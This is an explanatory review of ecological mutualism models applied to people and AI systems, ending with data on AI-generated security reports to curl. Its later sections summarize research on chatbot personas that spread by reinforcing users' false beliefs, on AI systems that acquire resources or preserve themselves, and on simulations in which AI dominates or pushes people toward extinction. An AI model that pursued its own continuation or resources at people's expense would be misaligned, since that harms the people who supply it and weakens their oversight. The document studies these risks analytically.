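The crayfish experiments are the best evidence that the total effect can change from positive to negative as partners become more numerous, and the chub experiment suggests that it can also change in the other direction. The experiments on ants and sap-feeding insects mostly support a benefit that shrinks. These experiments test the curves, but ecologists have hardly tested the models' predictions about what happens when both populations respond to each other.

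Two of the studies were too short to follow a population from one generation to the next. Silknetter and colleagues collected eggs three days after a nest appeared, before any could hatch and add to the population. Morales followed treehoppers for about seven weeks, but the species has only one generation a year. In the fish and crayfish experiments, researchers set the starting numbers of chubs, shiners and adult crayfish, so the experiments could not show whether an exploited population would recover, settle at a lower density or die out.

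Another reason is that most of the experiments measured only one side of the interaction. The growth of a crayfish with 12 worms gives one point on the curve for the crayfish. A model of both populations also needs a second curve, showing how the growth of the worm population depends on the number of crayfish. Branchiobdellidans can survive for long periods without a host, but as far as is known, they reproduce only on a living crustacean. They are therefore obligate partners, and in the two-way model an obligate exploiter that drives its partner to extinction dies out too. The experiments on individual crayfish do not show whether worms could become numerous enough to drive a crayfish population to extinction.

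Hale and Valdovinos find that many models of mutualism predict thresholds below which one or both species collapse. The models' agreement suggests that the prediction does not depend on any one set of equations, but confirming it requires observing a collapse. A direct test would start many pairs of populations at different densities in otherwise identical conditions and let both species grow freely. If pairs started at some densities coexisted and pairs started at others always lost a species, the boundary between those densities would be the edge of an extinction basin.

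Such a test would have to continue after both populations had begun to increase. In the earlier example of two-way exchange, the pairs that started with 10 and 12 suppliers were both growing after two years, but only one survived. The researchers would also have to distinguish overexploitation from a shortage of partners. Adding consumers to a pair near the boundary would worsen overexploitation but could rescue suppliers that were declining for lack of partners.

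The bacterial cultures described in the previous section provide the closest evidence on population cycles, but they do not confirm that a partner's shift from help to harm can drive a cycle. Ciliates and their algae might provide a better test, because they reproduce quickly and researchers can adjust the light to change how much the algae benefit the ciliates. If populations cycled only at light levels that allowed the algae to shift from helpful to harmful, that shift would be a likely cause of the cycles.

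## What keeps a mutualism from turning harmful

In the models of one-way and two-way exchange, a partner that becomes too numerous can drive its supplier to extinction. None of the field experiments described so far recorded such a collapse. This may be because pairs that collapsed long ago can no longer be studied, or because many surviving pairs have limits on the partner that the simplest equations leave out. Holland and colleagues suggest that a species whose costs rise with its partner's numbers will have some way of holding those numbers down, especially if the two cannot live apart.

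In the one-way model, such limits can lower the consumer's growth when rare (r₂), lower the most it can gain from the supplier (a₂₁) or make crowding reduce its growth more (d₂). They can also lower the most that each consumer takes from the supplier (b₁). With the illustrative values used earlier, halving b₁ raises the number of consumers that each supplier can tolerate from about three to about six.

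### A cactus that drops its fruit

Senita moths pollinate the flowers of the senita cactus and lay eggs in them. Each fruit holds enough food for one larva, and a fruit in which a larva develops produces no seeds. The cactus also drops many of its flowers and young fruits, and any eggs or larvae inside them die.

Holland and colleagues modelled this with several sets of assumptions. In one version, moths visit flowers at random and lay eggs only in flowers they pollinate. Let P be the number of cacti, x the number of moths per flower and A the share of flowers that the cacti drop. With the published values, the equations are:

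per-capita growth rate of cacti = 2.6(1 − A)(e⁻²ˣ − e⁻⁴ˣ) − 0.1 − 0.001P

per-capita growth rate of moths = (1 − A)(1 − e⁻²ˣ)/x − 1

Here e is about 2.718. The share of flowers that moths pollinate is 1 − e⁻⁴ˣ, and the share in which a larva survives is 1 − e⁻²ˣ. The difference, e⁻²ˣ − e⁻⁴ˣ, is the share that can produce seeds. The number 2.6 is 20 flowers per cactus times 0.13 new cacti per ripe fruit. The published moth equation also contains the factor 0.13, but the calculations here omit it because moths could not replace themselves if it were included.

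Setting both growth rates to zero gives the following equilibria.

| Share of flowers dropped | Moths per flower | Cacti | Moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 321 | 5,100 |
| 0.21 | 0.50 | 378 | 3,800 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 355 | 2,500 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 108 | 210 |
| 0.48 | none | 0 | 0 |

Dropping some fruit increases the number of cacti because most of the dropped fruit would have produced no seeds anyway. When the cacti drop nothing, larvae occupy 83% of the pollinated flowers. A cactus that drops one of these loses no seeds and kills a larva that might have become an egg-laying moth. As moths become scarcer, more of the dropped fruit is free of larvae, and the cacti lose more than they gain. If the cacti drop about 48% or more of their fruit, too few moths remain to pollinate them, and both species die out.

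In this version, the cacti benefit at the moths' expense. The result changes when the model includes senita moths' actual habit of spreading their eggs evenly among flowers. With an average of two eggs per flower, all of which survive, random laying leaves about 14% of flowers without an egg, while even laying leaves none. Spreading eggs evenly is good for each larva, which is less likely to share a fruit, but it can be disastrous for the population. With the published values and no dropped fruit, the larvae eventually destroy all the fruit. The cacti die out first, followed by the moths.

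When the cacti drop 45% of their flowers, a stable equilibrium returns. Each moth leaves fewer surviving young than it would at the same density if the cacti dropped none, but cacti remain for the next generation of moths. Harming a partner can therefore help both species if the partner would otherwise destroy what it depends on. Holland and colleagues do not give separate values for the number of eggs a moth lays and the chance that each survives, so the smallest share of dropped flowers that would prevent extinction is unknown.

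Dropping fruit lowers a₂₁, the most that the moths can gain in the consumer's equation, and also the most that the cactus can gain from pollination. Cacti need not have evolved the habit to control moths, since they also drop fruit when they lack the water to ripen it. Senita cacti and yuccas, which have similar moths, consistently ripen few fruits even when they receive enough pollen.

### Crayfish that remove their cleaners

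Crayfish can remove worms by scraping them with their legs or grabbing them with their claws. Farrell placed 10 large worms on each of 17 New River crayfish, a species that typically carries 3 to 10 worms at the sizes tested. Males removed more worms than females during the first half-hour, but after three days both sexes had similar numbers left. When Farrell gave 12 other crayfish of this species a single worm each, only one crayfish groomed at its worm, and all 12 still had their worms a day later.

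Farrell concludes that crayfish tolerate a few worms and remove the excess, but the results do not show that the risk to each worm rises with the number of worms. If every worm had a 10% chance of being removed, regardless of how many others were present, then 12 worms, each alone on a crayfish, would all survive about 28% of the time. The share of grooming aimed at worms also did not differ significantly between crayfish with one worm and crayfish with ten.

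*Multiple mechanisms of partner regulation may maintain symbiont densities at beneficial levels* (Creed and Brown, 2013) reports a longer experiment that provides better evidence. Crayfish started with 2, 5 or 10 large worms and were followed for 70 days. They removed excess large worms early on. The remaining worms laid their cocoons during the first three weeks, with the most per worm at intermediate densities. By the end, the three groups no longer differed in their total number of worms.

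Removal by the host and poorer breeding among crowded worms therefore both limited the worm population. Both make the worms' growth rate fall more steeply as their numbers rise, which corresponds to a higher d₂.

The number of worms a crayfish tolerates also depends on how useful they are. Farrell gave one worm to each of 12 *Orconectes cristavarius*, a second crayfish species from the same river. Eight groomed at the worm, and five had removed it within a day. In laboratory tests, this species' blood inhibited *E. coli* more strongly than the New River crayfish's blood did, so *O. cristavarius* may keep its own gills clean and need worms less. Only 10 of 171 wild *Orconectes* carried any worms.

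Thomas and Creed likewise found that removal depended on both how fouled the crayfish were and how many worms they started with. Skelton, Creed and Brown (2014) found that tolerance also changes with age (*Ontogenetic shift in host tolerance controls initiation of a cleaning symbiosis*). This fits the evidence that worms help older crayfish more than young ones.

This kind of control depends on the host's health. Farrell expects that disease, pollution or extreme temperatures could leave crayfish too weak to remove worms, which could then multiply on the hosts least able to bear the damage.

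### A host that rations its algae

The ciliate *Paramecium bursaria* encloses each of its algae separately and may control them by digesting some or limiting their nitrogen supply. Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, grew this ciliate with and without its algae at four levels of light. In the dark, ciliates with algae declined. In the brightest light, they grew about five times as fast as ciliates without algae when food was scarce, and about twice as fast when it was plentiful.

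The number of algae per host was highest in dim light and lowest in the brightest light. The ciliate most likely reduces their number in bright light because each alga makes more sugar, so fewer are enough. Bright light itself did not seem to harm the algae, since those grown outside a host kept increasing as the light became stronger. Algae inside a host also photosynthesised less efficiently at every light level, which suggests that the host was keeping them short of nitrogen.

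In the equations, rationing nitrogen lowers both the host's loss to each alga (b₁) and the algae's maximum gain (a₂₁). Digesting algae adds to their death rate. These controls protect the host, but they did not produce a mutualism in this experiment. The algae were never more abundant inside hosts than when grown alone, and the gap was widest in bright light, where the host gained most. Lowe and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as exploitation by the host.

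That conclusion depends on comparing algae in hosts with algae cultured without predators or parasites. In a pond, as Lowe and colleagues acknowledge, ciliates may protect their algae from both, and the algae might then benefit too.

The results also complicate the experiments suggested earlier, in which researchers would dim the light to reduce the algae's benefit to the host. The host changes how many algae it carries when the light changes, so researchers would have to count the algae at each light level. Otherwise they could mistake an effect of density for an effect of light, or the reverse.

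### Nests, enemies and rivals

A partner can also run out of something that the exchange does not supply. Ants that live in hollow thorns, for example, need nesting space as well as food, so the plant's supply of thorns limits the size of the colony. In other cases the surroundings limit growth. Becks and colleagues give the example of shading, which can stop the growth of mutualists that need light. Predators and diseases could also limit the partner population if they kill a larger share of it when it is dense.

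The one-way model gives an idea of how much such limits matter. Suppose a shortage of nests doubles the consumer's crowding coefficient, d₂, from 0.01 to 0.02. The table compares the results.

| | d₂ = 0.01 | d₂ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers at the stable equilibrium | 60 | 78 |
| Consumers at the stable equilibrium | 90 | 45 |
| Suppliers at the saddle point | 29 | 11 |
| Consumers at the saddle point | 89 | 44 |
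| Outcome from 12 suppliers and 20 consumers | suppliers die out | both persist |

The extra limit shrinks the extinction basin and increases the number of suppliers. If the two species would have coexisted without the limit, it halves the consumers' density. If the consumers would instead have overexploited their suppliers and fallen back to a density of 30, the limit raises their density to 45.

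Competition for the same hosts can also act as a limit. In *Inherent Demographic Stability in Mutualist-Resource-Exploiter Interactions*, Lee (2015) modelled hosts that house one partner at a time, such as plants with nesting ants. A helpful partner competes for these hosts with an exploiter, which Lee defines as a competitor that does less for the host and gains by it. The exploiter produces more young and so claims a larger share of vacant hosts, which might seem enough for it to displace the helpful partner completely.

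In Lee's model, an exploiter often fails to take over because its hosts die sooner or produce fewer young. In an example based on Lee's values, a host with a helpful partner has a 95% chance of surviving each time interval and produces an average of 1.05 new hosts, compared with 75% and 0.15 for a host with an exploiter. The host population would double in each interval with helpful partners alone and shrink by 10% with exploiters alone.

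By Lee's criterion, the exploiter and the helpful partner both persist if the exploiter produces between about 1.1 and 2.8 times as many young as the helpful partner. When exploiters are common, few new hosts appear. This hurts exploiters more than helpful partners because exploiters depend on finding vacant hosts. Helpful partners keep their hosts longer, and they make new hosts possible, which exploiters can then occupy. If the exploiter produces 1.88 times as many young, all three populations stay constant, with ten hosts occupied by exploiters for every one occupied by a helpful partner.

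Lee obtains a similar result for plants visited by a pollinator and a herbivore that eats young plants. The plants and pollinators alone would grow without limit, and the plants and herbivores alone would cycle, but the three together can settle at constant densities.

Exact constancy requires a precise balance of traits, so Lee expects slow growth or decline to be more common. The model also leaves out the harm that arises in the 2010 equations, because each host has only one partner, whose effect on it never changes. Lee therefore shows how exploiters can restrain a growing mutualism without destroying it, but not how a supplier survives having too many of its own partners.

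### How early and how strongly

All these limits prevent overexploitation under the same condition: the partner's growth has to stop at a density below the one where its total effect becomes negative. In the one-way model, that density is 3N₁ + 0.6. A consumer that gets the full benefit from its suppliers stops growing at 0.9/d₂. The limit is therefore strong enough if

0.9/d₂ < 3N₁ + 0.6

The required strength depends on how many suppliers there are.

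| Suppliers | Consumers become harmful above | d₂ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90.6 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 30.6 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.25 |

With 30 suppliers, ordinary crowding is almost exactly enough. If the limit takes effect only after the suppliers have fallen to 1, it has to be about 25 times as strong. By then the consumers may also be far above the threshold, so they would need to decline quickly rather than just stop growing.

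Delay adds to the problem because consumers keep multiplying before the supplier responds. A consumer population that grows at 0.9 a year multiplies about 2.5 times in a year if crowding does not slow it, so a supplier that takes a year to respond has to start when there are about 37 consumers, not 90. Crayfish seem to have a wide margin. They began removing worms within half an hour, whereas the worms laid their cocoons over three weeks. The crayfish also did this when they had 10 worms, fewer than the 12 that slowed crayfish growth in the field.

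A species can limit its partner's population without sensing its size. In the senita model, the cacti drop the same share of flowers however many moths there are. This limits the moths because they already compete for fruit, so any reduction in their breeding makes their population stop growing at a lower density. The limit can also be too strong. If the cacti drop half their flowers, they lose their only pollinator.

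### How often mutualisms break down

The broadest evidence on changes of sign comes from *How context dependent are species interactions?* (Chamberlain, Bronstein and Rudgers, 2014), which combined the results of 247 articles to compare mutualism, competition and predation under different conditions. Mutualism was the most likely to change sign and predation the least, but mutualism did not differ much from competition. Effects varied most between places and along gradients in the physical environment, and least with the presence or absence of a third species.

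The meta-analysis confirms that a mutualism's net effect can change sign, but it does not measure how often a rise in partner density makes a mutualism harmful. Sign changes across studies can also be partly due to chance. If the true effect is slightly positive everywhere, imprecise experiments will still find a negative effect in some places. Ecologists also tend to study changing conditions where they expect those conditions to matter.

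Evolution could weaken any of these limits by favouring partners that take more or give less, but researchers disagree about how likely mutualisms are to break down. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* describes breakdown as always likely, because natural selection favours partners that invest as little as possible, and cites Sachs and Simms (2006) in support. Frederickson (2017) argues in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* that breakdown is rare.

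The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "breakdown" can mean several things. In *Pathways to mutualism breakdown*, Sachs and Simms distinguish extinction, a shift to parasitism and a return to independent life. They report that evolutionary trees show relatively few shifts to parasitism, but show returns to independence in many kinds of organisms. Seed plants, for example, seem to have given up the most common type of mycorrhizal fungus about 25 separate times. These losses lasted only where the plants had another partner in their roots or another way to get nutrients.

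Later work also suggests that partners often leave a mutualism by becoming independent. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (2025) describes an experiment on bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids. Under stresses that threatened both partners, their mutualism broke down, and the bacteria probably survived by becoming able to live alone. *The evolution of mutualistic dependence*, a review, finds evidence that less dependent partners return to independence more often, and that mutualisms between obligate partners vary less with conditions.

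The low number of shifts to parasitism suggests that mutualists rarely evolve into parasites, but it is weaker evidence that changes in density rarely make a mutualism harmful. A partner can become too numerous without any change in its traits, and if both species then die out, neither leaves descendants to appear in an evolutionary tree. This may be part of why obligate pairs look stable.

*Context Dependency in Bark Beetle-Fungus Mutualisms Revisited* (2021) points out that a mutualism may have no harmful state to shift into if one species benefits from something the other does anyway, as ants do when they collect the waste of sap-feeding insects.

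## Applying the model to people and AI systems

In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether this holds for AI systems, which need people to supply electricity, hardware and money. People receive answers, software and other help in return, so the relationship resembles the exchanges in the ecological models. Other authors have compared AI and similar technologies to mutualists or parasites, but few ask whether the number of AI systems matters.

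### Phones, chatbots and personas

Rachael Brown, a philosopher, and Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist, argue that smartphones and their users are, at least some of the time, like parasites and hosts. In *Smartphones*, an ANU news release, Brown says that restoring a mutualism depends on detecting exploitation and being able to respond. Both are hard for phone users, because the exploitation is often hidden and people rely on their phones for tasks such as navigation. In *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks doubt that individuals can restore the mutualism alone and favour collective measures, such as Australia's ban on social media for under-age users.

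In Downes's summary, Brown and Brooks also say that a phone's activity partly reflects the goals of the companies behind it. A company, rather than the phone, may therefore gain from the user's attention. The same question of who benefits arises for AI.

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) model one person and one chatbot. The person can get information from the surroundings, which takes effort, or ask the chatbot, which is easier but less reliable. The more the person relies on the chatbot, the harder it becomes to manage without it. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this outcome characteristic of parasitism because the chatbot gains information while the person loses a skill. They use measures of shared information to judge whether the two have become a single unit. But a close connection could also be a mutualism, so identifying a parasite would require comparing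 how well the person does with and without the chatbot.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot "personas", characters that appear in long conversations and lead users to post text that calls up similar characters elsewhere. Lopez calls the relationship parasitic only if it harms the user, and believes it does in most cases, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Some readers thought this claim was poorly supported. Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands.

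In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas argues that the parasite is the pattern of text that spreads and the persona is only a symptom, so a friendly persona can belong to a harmful pattern. Douglas expects patterns that spread through public posts to do more harm than those that depend on a lasting private relationship, because a parasite that needs its host for a long time does badly if it ruins the host. The argument involves density only in its claim that selection would favour more harmful patterns if many competed for the same users.

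One reader commenting on *Persona Parasitology* objects that training and companies' goals, not natural selection, shape AI systems. In the same comments, Lopez reports that only about half of the tracked cases were still active by December. Several readers suspect that most cases came from a single model, GPT-4o. If so, a fault in one product would explain the wave of cases better than a rise in the number of AI systems would.

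### Two models of populations

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism", in which institutions keep the exchange between people and AI beneficial to both. Its simulations track human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Chakraborty ran them from a grid of starting values, and about 52.5% of the runs led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit. These percentages depend on the range of the grid, so they are not probabilities. A high initial level of AI development usually led to domination, much as too many consumers can start a collapse in the ecological models, but the level of AI development is not the same as the number of AI systems.

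In these simulations, an index of coexistence fell from 0.991 to 0.320 without governance, and to 0.352 when governance was so strict that it suppressed AI development.

Lo and Zhao measure numbers more directly. In their model, an aligned action is one that provides a service to people and costs an AI system some of the resources it could have used to multiply. A self-directed action puts all those resources into multiplying. From time to time, a failure hits every AI system of the same lineage, meaning those that share a design and infrastructure. If people then prefer to restore the systems that helped them, aligned behaviour works like insurance. When people offer no other reward, selection favours this share of aligned actions:

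aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(u/v)/r

Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and c is the cost of an aligned action. People direct their help with accuracy s, and r is 2s − 1. The last term compares u, the capacity of AI systems to restore themselves, with v, the capacity people provide for each system. If the result is negative, the share is zero.

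In one of Lo and Zhao's illustrations, p is 0.05, c is 0.10, s is 0.98 and u is 0.5. People have a fixed total capacity of 1, so v shrinks as the AI population grows. The aligned share falls from 0.43 when the AI population is 0.1 to 0.23 when it is 0.5, and reaches zero at 0.97, where population growth alone has removed the incentive to help people.

The effect of AI on human population growth also depends on this share:

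effect on people = exposure × [aligned share × benefit − (1 − aligned share) × harm]

Exposure rises with the amount of AI per person. If the aligned share is constant, more AI makes the net effect larger but doesn't change whether it is good or bad. That changes only because selection alters what AI systems do. For example, if the benefit coefficient is twice the harm coefficient, AI becomes harmful once the aligned share drops below one third. With the values above, this happens at an AI population of about 0.30.

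In Chakraborty's general equations, AI's direct effect on people also never changes sign, because it is proportional to the level of AI. Neither model uses the equations of Holland and DeAngelis, and no published model of people and AI appears to. Applying those equations therefore requires deciding what their variables and terms represent for people and AI.

### What counts as density, supply and benefit

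The one-way model is the better starting point because people supply resources and AI systems mainly provide services. Serving users takes computing time that an AI system could have used for something else, but like the foraging time that ants lose while guarding, this needs no separate loss term.

The density of AI could mean the number of running copies, but a copy of a large model uses more electricity and usually does more than a copy of a small one. Many copies may also work on a single task. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026.

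Lo and Zhao count computing power instead. Their unit is the amount needed to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several units. This is similar to how ecologists use biomass, but it doesn't account for gains in efficiency. If engineers halve the computing power that a task requires, the same hardware can do twice as much work while the measured density stays the same.

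The share of tasks that AI performs would reflect such gains, but it combines the number of systems with their ability and cannot exceed 100%. Computing power per person is the simplest choice for an illustration, with ability treated separately.

Chakraborty lists data, energy, maintenance, evaluation, legal permission and social legitimacy among the things AI systems need from people. AI systems can use some of these without depleting them. Copying a text leaves the author with the text, unlike an hour of attention, which is gone once a person spends it on a chatbot. The author may still lose readers to an AI system that competes with the text, but this harm is different from depletion.

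How fast the cost per person rises also depends on supply. AI's use of electricity costs other customers little if power companies can expand cheaply, but raises prices for everyone if they cannot. Holland and DeAngelis assume that the cost rises in proportion to the number of consumers, which is only one possibility.

Population growth is the wrong measure of the outcome for people, because they can live well while having few children. Welfare per head is more relevant, but it brings back the problem of units, since someone has to decide how many hours of saved work make up for a lost job or a higher electricity bill.

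### An illustration with invented numbers

Over a few years, the amount of AI can change much faster than the number of people. Treating the number of people as constant turns the supplier's equation in the one-way model into an equation for AI per person. With welfare in place of population growth, it becomes

welfare per head = w + Bx/(h + x) − kx

where x is the amount of AI per person and w is welfare without AI. B is the most that AI can add, and h is the amount of AI per person that provides half of that. The cost of each unit of AI per person is k. In the original notation, B is c₁a₁₂, k is approximately q₁b₁, and h is h₂ divided by the number of people.

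Suppose w = 1, B = 0.6, h = 0.3 and k = 0.02. The values of B, h and k come from an earlier example of a benefit that levels off. None of the four values is an estimate for AI.

| AI per person | Benefit | Cost | Welfare per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 1.44 |
| 2.7 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 1.38 |
| 29.7 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

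As in that example, welfare peaks at x = √(Bh/k) − h = 2.7, and the gain falls to zero at x = B/k − h = 29.7. If AI per person doubled every year, it would take about three and a half years to go from the first point to the second. Throughout that time, people would be right to say that AI had made them better off, even though their welfare was falling.

People have limited time to use what AI systems produce, which is one reason to expect benefits to level off. AI systems that carry out research on their own might not face that limit, in which case there might be no threshold.

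### Harm without harmful goals

In the illustration, each AI system behaves the same way at a density of 30 as at 3. Many accounts of danger from AI start instead from the systems' goals. Omohundro, whom Lo and Zhao cite, argued in 2008 that capable goal-directed systems may develop incentives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI*, an essay responding to Lopez, extends the word "parasitic" to systems that use people to advance machines' goals.

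Researchers would need to test the two explanations differently. If the danger lies in a system's goals, they might find it by studying that system closely. If it lies in density, they could examine every system separately and find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the systems' combined effect. Better goals would help only if they made the systems more beneficial or less harmful, for example by making them use less electricity or compete less for attention.

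*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also argues that AI can endanger people without a sudden takeover, because small improvements can weaken their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thinking. This danger could grow with the amount of AI in use. Unlike the harm in the illustration, it might not disappear when that amount falls, since people may be unable to regain the influence they have lost.

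AI systems that tried to acquire resources would take more from each person, so they would become harmful at a lower density. In Lo and Zhao's model, the number of AI systems changes their behaviour through selection, which can be slow. In one set of simulations, the systems took a median of 600 to 2,200 training cycles to approach the behaviour that selection favoured, or 12 to 45 human generations if each contains 50 cycles. In the illustration, by contrast, the burden on people rises as soon as the systems are running.

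### What dependence on people would protect

AI systems still need people to build and maintain their hardware and power supply, so in ecological terms they are obligate partners. In Holland and DeAngelis's model, both obligate and facultative exploiters can destroy their partner. An obligate exploiter then dies out too, while a facultative one persists.

Lo and Zhao reach a more favourable result. In their model, AI cannot drive the human population to zero if AI systems cannot restore themselves after failures and people's capacity to restore them shrinks with the human population. The results differ because the consumer declines at different speeds. In the ecological example, an obligate exploiter declines slowly after nearly eliminating its supplier. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, people decline first, but each failure then destroys more of the AI population because people can repair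 less of it. AI collapses while some people remain, and the human population recovers.

The outcome is less certain when AI systems can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations with the same parameters and starting populations but different random failures. In one, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI growth enough for the human population to keep growing, which strengthened the incentive for AI to help. In the other, there was only one failure, so AI multiplied faster and people declined towards extinction. In 52% of 1,000 such runs, the aligned share rose high enough within ten human generations to sustain human growth.

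AI systems' dependence on people also does not ensure that they help people. If people restore helpful and unhelpful systems equally, selection does not favour helping, because it uses resources and brings no advantage over competitors. Selection can stop favouring helping even if people restore only helpful systems. When failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of a system's resources, this happens once the systems' own capacity for restoration reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

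AI systems may also depend on only some people, because power stations, chip factories and data centres need a small part of the world's workforce. If AI harmed everyone else, it might still get the electricity and hardware it runs on. A plant species has no comparable group that can keep feeding the ants while the rest of the population declines, so the ecological model overstates how much AI would lose by exploiting people.

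People can become dependent as well. At a density of 40, welfare in the illustration is 0.80, below the 1.00 that people would have without AI. But suppose they have lost skills, as in Hu-Bolz and Stovold's scenario, and could now reach only 0.70 without it. Removing AI would make them worse off until they recovered those skills. Comparing their welfare with and without AI would therefore show a benefit, even though they would have been better off if they had never become dependent.

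### Where the analogy is weak

Unlike plants and ants, which do not choose their population sizes, investors, companies and governments decide how much AI to build. They can expand it in expectation of profits long before it provides benefits, and they can stop expanding it while it is still useful, so AI growth need not follow the consumer's equation. Whether AI passes the threshold depends partly on who bears the cost.

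Suppose everyone is alike and adds AI as long as the personal benefit exceeds the personal cost. Users who bear the full cost of their AI stop at 2.7 units, where welfare is highest. If they bear a tenth of the cost and the rest is spread over everyone, they stop at 9.2. Only if they bear a hundredth do they reach 29.7, where the whole benefit has disappeared. Users who pay for most of the electricity and hardware would stop well before that, while users of free services might not. A tax equal to the cost each unit imposes on others would bring them back to 2.7. Such a tax is one form of the collective response that Brown and Brooks recommend for phones.

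In the ecological model, the collapse reinforces itself because fewer and fewer suppliers share the loss. That is also less plausible here, because people whose welfare falls usually remain alive, so the number sharing the loss does not shrink. A similar spiral would require people to lose income, skills or political influence in a way that made the next loss larger.

The ecological models usually hold each species' traits constant, but AI's abilities can change within months. If the maximum benefit B rises as fast as the amount of AI per person, AI may never reach the threshold. But greater ability can also increase the harm, for example by allowing AI to replace more workers. If B doubles and the harm coefficient k triples, the highest possible welfare rises from 1.49 to 1.92, while the threshold falls from 29.7 to 19.7. People could then gain more from a moderate amount of AI, but AI would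 become harmful at a lower amount per person.

Measuring AI by a single density also hides differences between systems. In an article for Daily Maverick (2025), Brooks objects to predictions that set humanity against one unified AI and compares the spread of AI into many uses with the diversification of microbes, plants and animals. A program that detects tumours and one that sends fraudulent messages may use the same computing power, but their benefits and harms differ greatly. If fraud programs replaced tumour detectors, AI would become more harmful even if density stayed the same. A useful model would need separate curves for different uses, as ecologists need separate curves for ants that defend a cactus well and ants that defend it poorly.

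Average welfare can be just as misleading, because benefits and harms fall on different people. Suppose that a tenth of the population receives all the benefits in the illustration while everyone is harmed equally. AI then leaves the other nine-tenths worse off at every density. At a density of 2.7, where average welfare peaks at 1.49, the favoured tenth has a welfare of about 6.3 and everyone else has 0.95, slightly less than without AI.

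## Measured benefits and costs as AI use grows

The AI curves in the previous section used invented numbers, but real figures now exist for some uses of AI. Since 2025, AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software and to write research papers. People still have to check the results, and the number of checkers has not grown as fast as the output. Their records show how much each checker's workload has grown and, less clearly, what the extra output is worth.

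### Security reports to curl

curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Anyone can report a security flaw, and a small team of maintainers checks each claim. Team members receive no pay for this role, although support contracts let some of them work on curl full time.

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl almost 30 years ago, has published figures on these reports. In September 2025, the team had seven members and received three or four reports a week (Stenberg 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). By May 2026, it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg 2026, *The pressure*). By October, the team had shrunk to six (Stenberg, *The 2026 curl team*). In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described several days with about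 ten new reports each. In his 21 November email, he counted eight for the whole week.

| Time | Reports per week | Team members | Reports per member per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Peak in October 2026 | about 70 | 6 | 12 |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | 6 | 1.3 |

The last column is only a rough measure of what the previous section called AI per person, because people wrote some of the 2025 reports without AI. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that by October 2026, AI had played a part in all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months.

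The team bears nearly all of the burden. Assessing a report takes hours or days and usually involves several members. If each report took one person half a day, ten a day would keep five people busy full time. In May, Stenberg spent almost every working day on the reports and had less time for other work on curl.

Producing reports costs far less than checking them. In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would cost about $128,000, some 400 times as much as the scan. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and the company sells security products, but even at two minutes per finding, checking would cost 27 times as much as scanning.

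### What the reports are worth

Early AI reports of security flaws in curl did little good. Many described flaws that did not exist, and on 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for finding them. False reports almost disappeared that spring. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the share of reports that described a real vulnerability at 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024, before the surge in AI reports. The tracking site stack.watch lists 9 published vulnerabilities for curl in 2025 and 69 so far in 2026.

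At three or four reports a week, 9 vulnerabilities a year would be about 5% of reports. The average report therefore became more useful as the number of reports increased, probably because AI improved. If the benefit had levelled off, the average report would have become less useful. In the previous section's notation, the maximum benefit B rose along with the amount of AI.

Testing whether a benefit levels off would require the tools to stay the same while their use increased. A scan in May 2026 came somewhat closer to this by applying Anthropic's Mythos, a strong new model, to code that other AI tools had already searched. Those tools had led to 200–300 corrections in eight to ten months. Mythos found about 20 ordinary bugs and reported five vulnerabilities, of which the team confirmed one. Stenberg concluded that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find because the easy ones were gone.

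Many vulnerabilities still remained. In October, curl released fixes for 22 at once, including the first since 2023 that the team rated high severity (Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Anthropic had found that one, according to Stenberg's email of 14 November. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the security firm Aisle, which also uses AI, had found 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person ever had. An ecologist who had looked only at the May scan would have concluded too early that the benefit was levelling off.

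The evidence for a falling benefit is stronger when severity is considered. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg (2026) notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the 11% confirmation rate was below the year's average, but the team had also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

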